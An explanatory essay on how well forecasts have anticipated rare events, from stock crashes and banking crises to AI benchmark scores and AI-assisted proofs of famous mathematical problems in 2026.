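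That 6% is not necessarily what investors believe. A dollar is worth more to most people after a crash, when they have lost money elsewhere, so they will pay more than the expected payout for it, as homeowners do for fire insurance. If p is the actual probability of a crash and a dollar after a crash is worth m times as much to investors as a dollar otherwise, then, ignoring interest, the price of the contract is

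q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If the actual probability is 2% and m is 3, q is 0.06 / 1.04, or 5.8%. Economists call q the risk-neutral probability because it would equal the actual probability if investors were indifferent to risk, which would make m equal to 1. A price of about 6 cents could therefore come from investors who are indifferent to risk and think a crash has a 6% chance, or from strongly risk-averse investors who put the chance at 2%.

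Crashes have been too rare to distinguish reliably between these explanations. Even 20 years without a crash would favour the lower figure by only about five to one.

Option prices have, on average, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of a crash. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) reports that between 1996 and 2020 they implied an average 6.2% chance of the US market falling by at least 15% within six months, which is close to how often such falls have happened since 1926. This suggests that the prices were well calibrated, but it doesn't show whether they implied a higher chance before crashes than at other times.

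### October 1987 and September 2008

On 19 October 1987 US shares suffered their worst one-day crash, and few economic events at the time could explain it. In *Crash of '87*, Bates (1999) raises the possibility that the market crashed because people expected it to, and tests this using the prices of options on S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 1987.

Options that insure against a large fall in stock prices became unusually expensive in the year before the crash of October 1987. Bates's *The Crash of '87* fitted a model that allows for sudden jumps in price and found that, between October 1986 and August 1987, option prices implied fear of a crash. But in the two months before the crash, neither the model nor a simpler comparison of option prices showed strong fear.

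According to a 2011 Chicago Fed working paper on the prices of put options, the 1987 crash had little effect on the wider economy but permanently changed how investors price options on share indices. Bates (1997), in *Post-'87 Crash Fears in S&P 500 Futures Options*, found that a model with sudden jumps explained prices from 1988 to 1993 more plausibly than one in which volatility only varied gradually. Investors had learned that such crashes were possible, but a consistently high price for insurance against a crash doesn't indicate when one will happen.

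Most of the evidence for 2008 covers the period after the panic had started. The US had been in recession since December 2007, yet the S&P 500 still stood near 1,300 at the end of August 2008, just before its sharpest falls. In *Anatomy of a meltdown*, Birru and Figlewski (2012) used option prices to track investors' expectations that autumn, when volatility within the trading day rose to five times its level two years earlier. Data on how the market reacted to extreme stress are much less useful than a warning in August would have been.

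### Investors' own estimates

Surveying investors avoids the problem of separating their beliefs from the price of insurance, but their answers have other problems. The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and professional investors since 1989. Among other things, he asks them for the probability of a "catastrophic" US stock market crash in the next six months, like those of 28 October 1929 and 19 October 1987.

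The average answer in Goetzmann and colleagues' sample of 16,214 responses was 19.3%, while the historical frequency was about 1.7%. A few very high answers pull up the average, but the median was still 10% between 1989 and 2015, according to *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

That 1.7% comes from two crashes in the 118 half-years between late October 1929 and the end of 1988. With so few events, a true rate between 0.2% and 6% is plausible, but even 6% is well below the typical answer. A steady 10% chance would have produced about five such crashes between 1989 and 2015, and there were none.

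The investors' estimates of the chance of a one-day crash were also much higher than the chance of a 15% fall over six months implied by option prices. A one-day crash is less likely, so the investors' estimates should have been lower.

Part of the explanation may be availability bias, the tendency to judge an event as likely because examples come easily to mind. *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) found that investors gave higher estimates of the chance of a crash when the financial press had drawn attention to bad market news, and also after earthquakes, which have no obvious bearing on the national stock market. The 2024 study used postcodes to find respondents who had recently had an earthquake or a large lottery win nearby. Frightening news was associated with higher crash estimates, and pleasant news with lower ones.

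The wording of the question seems to matter less. In an online test with 500 people, removing the word "catastrophic", or replacing the two historical dates with a 20% fall, changed the answers by only about one percentage point. But participants answered every version with a percentage. In a survey about extinction risk, members of the public gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds instead, so the percentage scale could explain part of the gap.

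The answers had some meaning, since people who gave higher probabilities were also more inclined to sell their shares, but they were poor estimates of how often crashes happen. Investors erred in the opposite direction from the economists who failed to forecast recessions. One likely reason is that the survey asked how likely a frightening event was, whereas the economists had to give a single number for growth, which doesn't show unlikely outcomes.

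### Credit booms and banking crises

The strongest evidence that financial trouble can be foreseen comes from data on borrowing. Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the US response to the 2008 crisis, have described financial crises as largely unpredictable. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested this view on data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It used a list of banking crises, defined as either a fall of more than 30% in bank shares with widespread bank failures, or a panic in which lenders pulled their money out of banks.

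Fast credit growth alone was a weak signal. The researchers got much better results by looking for years in which credit and asset prices had both risen quickly over the previous three years. They called these years the "red zone", and it came in two forms:

- For businesses, growth in debt relative to national income was in the top fifth of all observations, and growth in share prices was in the top third.
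- For households, the same cutoffs applied to household debt and house prices.

The table shows the chance of a crisis starting within each period, compared with years when credit and prices had grown at a moderate rate.

| Period | Business red zone | Middling business growth | Household red zone | Middling household growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 years | 26.7% | 6.8% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
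| 3 years | 45.3% | 8.0% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 4 years | 48.0% | 10.2% | 41.2% | 6.7% |

The three-year chance of a crisis was lower when business debt and share prices had not both grown fast. It was about 19% when only business debt had grown fast, and 11.5% when share prices had grown fast but business debt had grown slowest. The paper's explanation is that rapid growth in both suggests lenders have become too willing to lend, which makes later losses more likely.

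Crises can also come from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Taking this into account, the model put the chance of a crisis in Germany within three years at 37%, and one began in 2008.

A warning system based on the red zone still raises many false alarms. Loosening the thresholds catches more crises but makes each warning less reliable.

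| Warning | Country-years with a warning | Crisis within three years | Crises with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 |
| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either, with looser thresholds | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 |

With the looser thresholds, the system missed nine crises, but seven of these came soon after an earlier crisis, when credit and prices had little chance to boom again.

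The table contains fewer independent cases than it appears to, because warnings often last several years and many countries had a crisis in 2007 or 2008. The thresholds are also based on the whole period, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. However, Greenwood and colleagues found similar results when they set the thresholds using only earlier data, and also when they ended the analysis before the 2008 crisis, which makes hindsight a less likely explanation.

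Bad economic results did not usually follow false alarms. Three years after a false alarm, output was about 1.3% higher than usual if the alarm was for businesses and 0.9% lower if it was for households, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures don't measure the harm from reacting to a false alarm, which depends on what a government does.

The paper estimates that a crisis costs about 150% of one year's national income, because output usually stays below its pre-crisis path. It then considers a policy, such as making banks hold more capital, that would reduce this loss by 30% but lower income by 1% a year for two years if no crisis was coming. Under these assumptions, the best warning rule would catch 68% of crises, and 31% of its warnings would be right. The 30% figure is the weak point because, according to the paper, there are no rigorous estimates of how much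 such policies help.

### Industries whose share prices have doubled

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. He argues that shares that have risen sharply don't, on average, go on to earn unusually low returns. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examined every case since 1928 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points.

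The study found 40 cases of a large rise in an industry's share prices. It counted a crash if shares fell by at least 40% from any point in the next two years, a far larger fall than that of AI shares in January 2025. The industries crashed in 21 of the 40 cases. The study then varied the size of the rise and repeated the test on sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Rise over two years | US cases | US cases that crashed | Foreign cases | Foreign cases that crashed |
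|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |

Yet Fama was right about average returns. After a US industry's share prices had doubled, its shares returned 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. The two-year average combines a 42% loss in the industries that crashed with a 46% gain in those that didn't.

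The same signal can precede opposite results, as it did in the software industry. Software shares met the test in August 1978 and returned 128% over the next two years. They met it again in March 1999 and rose another 59% over 11 months, but then fell, leaving a two-year return of −36%.

Crashes were more likely when volatility had risen, companies were issuing many new shares, younger companies had risen most, or prices had accelerated. High trading volume was common in both groups, so it did little to distinguish them. With only 40 US cases, some of these patterns could be due to chance, especially as four of the cases were technology industries in the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for having tested many patterns, and several patterns also held abroad, though the foreign booms often coincided with one another.

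### Knowing that risk is high and knowing when it will break

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. With conditions abroad included, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues' model put the chance of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. No crisis began within three years of the 2002 or 2003 warnings, so both count as false alarms in their table, and an official who took them seriously would have looked wrong for several years.

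Even in a business red zone, the chance of a crisis in the next year is only 13%, which helps to explain why growth forecasts can look complacent. Suppose a crisis would lower next year's growth by five points. If its chance rises from the usual 4% to 13%, expected growth should fall by slightly less than half a point, perhaps from 3% to 2.5%. A consensus forecast that fully accounted for the credit boom would therefore still look like a forecast of normal growth. Publishing the probability of a recession alongside the growth figure would show the added risk.

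How much the timing matters depends on who is using the warning. A trader who bets against an industry by selling borrowed shares loses money if prices keep rising, and can run out of money before a crash she correctly predicted. In the 21 US cases that ended in a crash, shares rose by another 30% on average before they peaked. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and more than doubled over the next 17 months. A trader who had borrowed and sold $100 of them when they met the test would have been down $113 at the peak, before the shares fell by 68%.

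A bank regulator can usually wait longer. Using the same assumptions about costs, suppose that stricter capital rules from 2002 had lowered US income by 1% a year for five years, a total of 5% of a year's income. Reducing the loss from a crisis by 30% would have saved 45% of a year's income, so the rules would have been worthwhile if the chance of a crisis was above 11%. The model's estimate in 2002 was already 31%.

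## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and the Olympiad gold medal, 2021 to 2026

People who forecast AI progress usually learn whether they were right sooner than officials who warn of banking crises, who may wait years. This is because many of the forecasters' questions are about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The two most notable were MATH, a set of competition math problems without answer options, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

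In 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the record on that date was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the record was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters came closer on the other two benchmarks, where they slightly underestimated progress on understanding video and overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the system.

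Forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH. The record was about 7% until the day the question closed, when a system called Minerva raised it to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters still should have allowed for a result like Minerva's, but the top score on a given date depends heavily on when research teams publish.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, faced no such limit in a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500. It still gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and the record reached that score in 2022.

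The Hypermind forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH by mid-2025. That much predicted progress surprised Steinhardt, who thought most machine-learning researchers would have guessed lower. The Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on the first day of 2025.

Steinhardt published his own second-year forecasts in July 2022. The June 2023 record on MATH, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. Both outcomes were well within the range he expected, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer and got MATH roughly right, but they were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published advances would give 74.2%.

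A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), concludes from this contest that machine-learning researchers improved in the second year while superforecasters' predictions stayed too low. The evidence that researchers improved is weak because nobody recorded their forecasts in the first year. Steinhardt compared his memory of hallway conversations from that year with written forecasts from the second, which carried a small reward for accuracy.

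### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal comes from a larger contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in various threats to humanity. Over four stages, they discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and good written explanations, because they wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

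As an incentive on questions about years after 2030, participants also earned points for accurately predicting what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, notes that nobody knows whether people who are good at this also forecast accurately decades ahead.

The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them. The four results come from the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

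| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Three of the four results were low-probability events for the superforecasters, with a chance below 10%. For the specialists, only the Olympiad medal was.

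The four results were far from independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three tests and probably helped with the Olympiad too. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. If one development explains all four, the evidence is little stronger than a single row, or between two and four to one. The actual strength is somewhere between these figures, so the table is a good reason to prefer the specialists on AI benchmarks from that period, but a much weaker one than four separate misses would suggest.

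The superforecasters had warnings that progress could be fast. Minerva's MATH result came out while the tournament was running, and at least one team cited Steinhardt's contest in its written explanation as a reason not to underestimate progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters had put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, apparently without knowing about Minerva, and the record passed that level within a year. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but not by enough.

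Minerva seems to have had less effect on forecasts of the Olympiad. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review was surprised that Metaculus's expected date for a gold medal had hardly moved. Forecasters had some reason for caution, since Olympiad problems are much harder than most MATH problems and require full proofs. Still, the single jump from 7% to 50% on competition problems was some evidence that Olympiad-level performance might be closer than it looked.

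Participants could not change their answers after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2.3% figure measures foresight almost three years ahead. AI systems reached the Olympiad's silver-medal standard in July 2024, according to a post linked from *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a page about a public bet on the gold medal. The figure does not show what the same people would have forecast with a year to go.

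### The opposite error on green technology

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

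In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. These results could mean that the AI specialists understood their subject better, or that specialists are generally hopeful about the technologies they study and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations (roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th) and was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored far lower, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

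The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which would put the median near the 84th percentile of participants. Individuals had failed to beat the no-change rule. There was weak evidence that the median beat it, but the median did not beat trend extrapolation. On the Olympiad question, the no-change rule would have ruled out the gold medal.

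### Accuracy in the short run and beliefs about the long run

The Institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserved more trust. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

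People's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about these risks. The comparison is crude, though, because the accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone who understood AI progress very well but carbon capture poorly would have scored as average.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when they would not soon be embarrassed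 by the outcome.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. Only five AI specialists answered that question, according to another write-up by Hadshar.

### The survey of progress in 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey about AI progress in 2025 by the website AI Digest. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

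| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of the gain that people expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
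| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

On RE-Bench, the code the system starts with scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The last column gives the median respondent's expected rise as a percentage of the actual rise. That figure was 13% for MATH in Steinhardt's first year, so even the Cybench forecast was much better.

Four of the five results were above the median forecast and one was below it. If each result independently had an even chance of landing above the median, four or more would do so about 19% of the time, so there is no real sign that forecasters generally guess too low. Cybench was the clear exception, 20 points above the forecast. Based on respondents' stated reasons, Epoch suspects that many pointed to the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because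 they might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

The respondents were unusual in that half expected machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines before 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later, which is some evidence that the group's accuracy wasn't just the luck of people who always expect fast progress being right in a fast year. Some of the most confident also guessed too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of its forecasters did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two others did worst on RE-Bench, all by overestimating progress.

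### Horizon, trends and recent news

The survey respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, while the 2022 tournament's participants were forecasting two or three years ahead. A shorter horizon should help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt's forecasters were looking less than a year ahead in the first round and predicted only an eighth of the gain on MATH.

They also had little to extrapolate from. One reader of Steinhardt's review recalled that the only MATH results at the time were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. The reader suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed after publication. On a language test called LAMBADA, for example, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who used such changes as a base rate would not have predicted 50.3% on MATH, but might well have given it more than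 a tiny chance.

FrontierMath had almost no published trend, so a trend doesn't explain the forecasters' success on it. The record score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey period and the record rose to 24%. That announcement accounts for 57% of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. People who answered late in the survey already knew about it and had to forecast only the remaining 17 points.

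Recent news may also explain which forecasts were too low. The o3 announcement included new scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and respondents' forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath and too high for SWE-bench Verified. It included no scores for OSWorld or Cybench, and the forecasts for both were too low. RE-Bench fits this pattern less well, because its forecast was close even though o3 did not noticeably change the record. Five benchmarks are too few to prove that recent news made the difference, but it is the most plausible of the three explanations for the accurate FrontierMath forecast.

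Some of the newest information never reaches forecasters. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This was honest, but it kept the best-informed participant's knowledge out of the forecast.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) recounts a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI progress to be faster than it was. Correcting for that apparent optimism would have lowered the MATH forecast for 2022, which was already too low.

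### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger effort in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer a survey every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The Institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

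| Measure | When the panel answered | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | at least 33% shortly after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

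A FrontierMath problem might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median member of the public expected AI to solve 50% of these problems by 2030. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% more than three years early. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* is the source of the 94% figure. Todd (2026) wrote it after taking part in the panel, and it compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Forecasts about unsolved mathematical problems showed the same pattern.

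Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, the score that respondents to the AI Digest survey had predicted for that date at least half a year before Todd made his forecast. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than the survey respondents had expected by the end of 2025. Neither a longer horizon nor older information can easily explain so large a difference. Panel members may have started from a lower current score, or paid less attention to this benchmark because they were busy and had many questions to answer.

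The LiveCodeBench Pro result looks even worse for the experts, but it is less certain. The benchmark consists of hard programming problems, and soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The Institute highlighted this result in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

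With five successes in 15 attempts, a model's true success rate could plausibly be between 12% and 62%. The question counts the best score by any model, so a lucky result counts in full. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The forecast of 14% for 2026 was too low whichever figure is right, but calling this a five-year error relies heavily on a few programming problems.

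METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a system completes 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

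Those forecasts look like careful trend extrapolation. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the median expert's answer. One new model accounted for most of that increase in less than three weeks.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar error. In January 2026 the record for METR's easier standard, a 50% success rate, was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her median forecast at 24 hours to allow for some acceleration, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By early March that forecast already seemed "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

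Todd gives a similar reason for his own early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is reasonable given that uncertainty, but the median forecast will be too low whenever the faster trend continues.

He also admits to a mistake unrelated to acceleration, which was to think about low scores in percentage points rather than multiples. In multiples, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points will be far too low if the score keeps doubling. Multiples don't work for high scores, since a score of 60% cannot double, but forecasters can avoid this limit by working with the odds of solving a problem.

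Half of all results should fall above the median forecast, so a result above it is not in itself rare. To judge whether the panel thought these outcomes unlikely, we would need the probabilities its members gave to such high scores. The range of forecasts suggests that some members were much less surprised. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the highest quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure.

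Superforecasters no longer consistently expect less from AI than experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, the Institute asked when an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

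## The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026

Every benchmark problem has an answer that somebody already knows. Todd admits he expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new mathematical ideas. In 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, and within six months they had reached the most famous one.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
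|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI's AI agents |
| 6 October | Solutions to about 700 open problems, released together | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 23–24 November | Proofs that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI a few hours later |

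The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes it as "somewhat famous". The Navier–Stokes problem had far more prestige. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time.

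That proof is secure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found it and that a computer checked it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step. The Clay Institute can't award the prize yet because its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

### The Riemann hypothesis

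In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, prime numbers never stray far from a predictable average spacing. Mathematicians such as Terence Tao expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected link between existing kinds, so finding one looked like a hard test of AI's originality. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it.

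In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says that he chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities also confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar-looking statement. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his own checks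 on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

### What forecasters had expected

On 19 November, the day before the announcement, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) called AI a "forecasting anomaly". AI forecasting systems had caught up with the best humans on ordinary questions. But in the summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026.

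The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had put a similar question to its expert panel in 2025. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains how he answered it. The table sets the panel's forecasts beside others, including some that Häggström (2026) collected in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Source |
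|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium rank in about 2054 | Todd |
| FRI's experts | 2025 | 20% by 2030 | FRI |
| FRI's experts | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | Murphy and colleagues |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% that AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | Alexander |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2026 | Riemann resolved in the 2040s | Mowshowitz |
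| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026 | 10% that another Millennium problem falls in 2026 | Williams |
| Terence Tao | About October 2026 | AI-assisted proof of Riemann in 2050 | Häggström |
| Metaculus crowd | November 2026 | Riemann resolved in about 2035 | Häggström |

The 5% forecast was well above the historical rate, though it looks too low now. Mayland points out that the seven problems had been around for an average of about 100 years, and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, so the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six in any year would be about 6/700, or 0.9%. For half a year it would be about 0.4%, and the forecasters gave AI alone a chance twelve times as high.

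Low forecasts had also been right before. clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* asked Metaculus users how likely this was to happen before July 2025. The median forecast was 1%, and no AI system solved one in that time.

After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Counted from 8 September, that is at least 2.8% a month, compared with 0.9% a month for the earlier forecast of 5% over six months. If the two groups of forecasters were comparable, the surprise in September roughly tripled the rate they expected.

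That increase was probably too small, although there were reasonable grounds for caution. In September OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and it announced a solution to only one. A forecaster could fairly conclude that the company's best model couldn't yet prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the October release included a manuscript on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the same claim, and anyone following the subject had that evidence for six weeks. Tao seems to have suggested 2050 after the manuscript came out, though he was speculating in a talk and not giving a probability.

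### What counted as a solution

The question FRI put to its panel counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute declared it solved, so a correct proof alone was not enough. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier.

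Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. AI had solved or helped to solve two Millennium problems by the end of 2026, but his forecast will probably still score very well because he read the rules. Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". But if he was answering the panel's question, the answer will almost certainly be no, and 7% will have been slightly too high.

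Some bettors appear to have overlooked the prize's two-year rule. In June 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Under the rule, that would have required a winning solution published before 2026, and there was no accepted solution at the time. The bet looks like another overpriced long shot. The market's rules also exclude disproofs and counterexamples unless a contract specifically allows them, so traders may still dispute whether a proof that fluid flow can break down counts.

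### Forecasts that people forget to update

The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s to 2035 between July and November, which was still nine years too late. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to treat the figure as a current prediction, because many users enter a date and don't return to update it.

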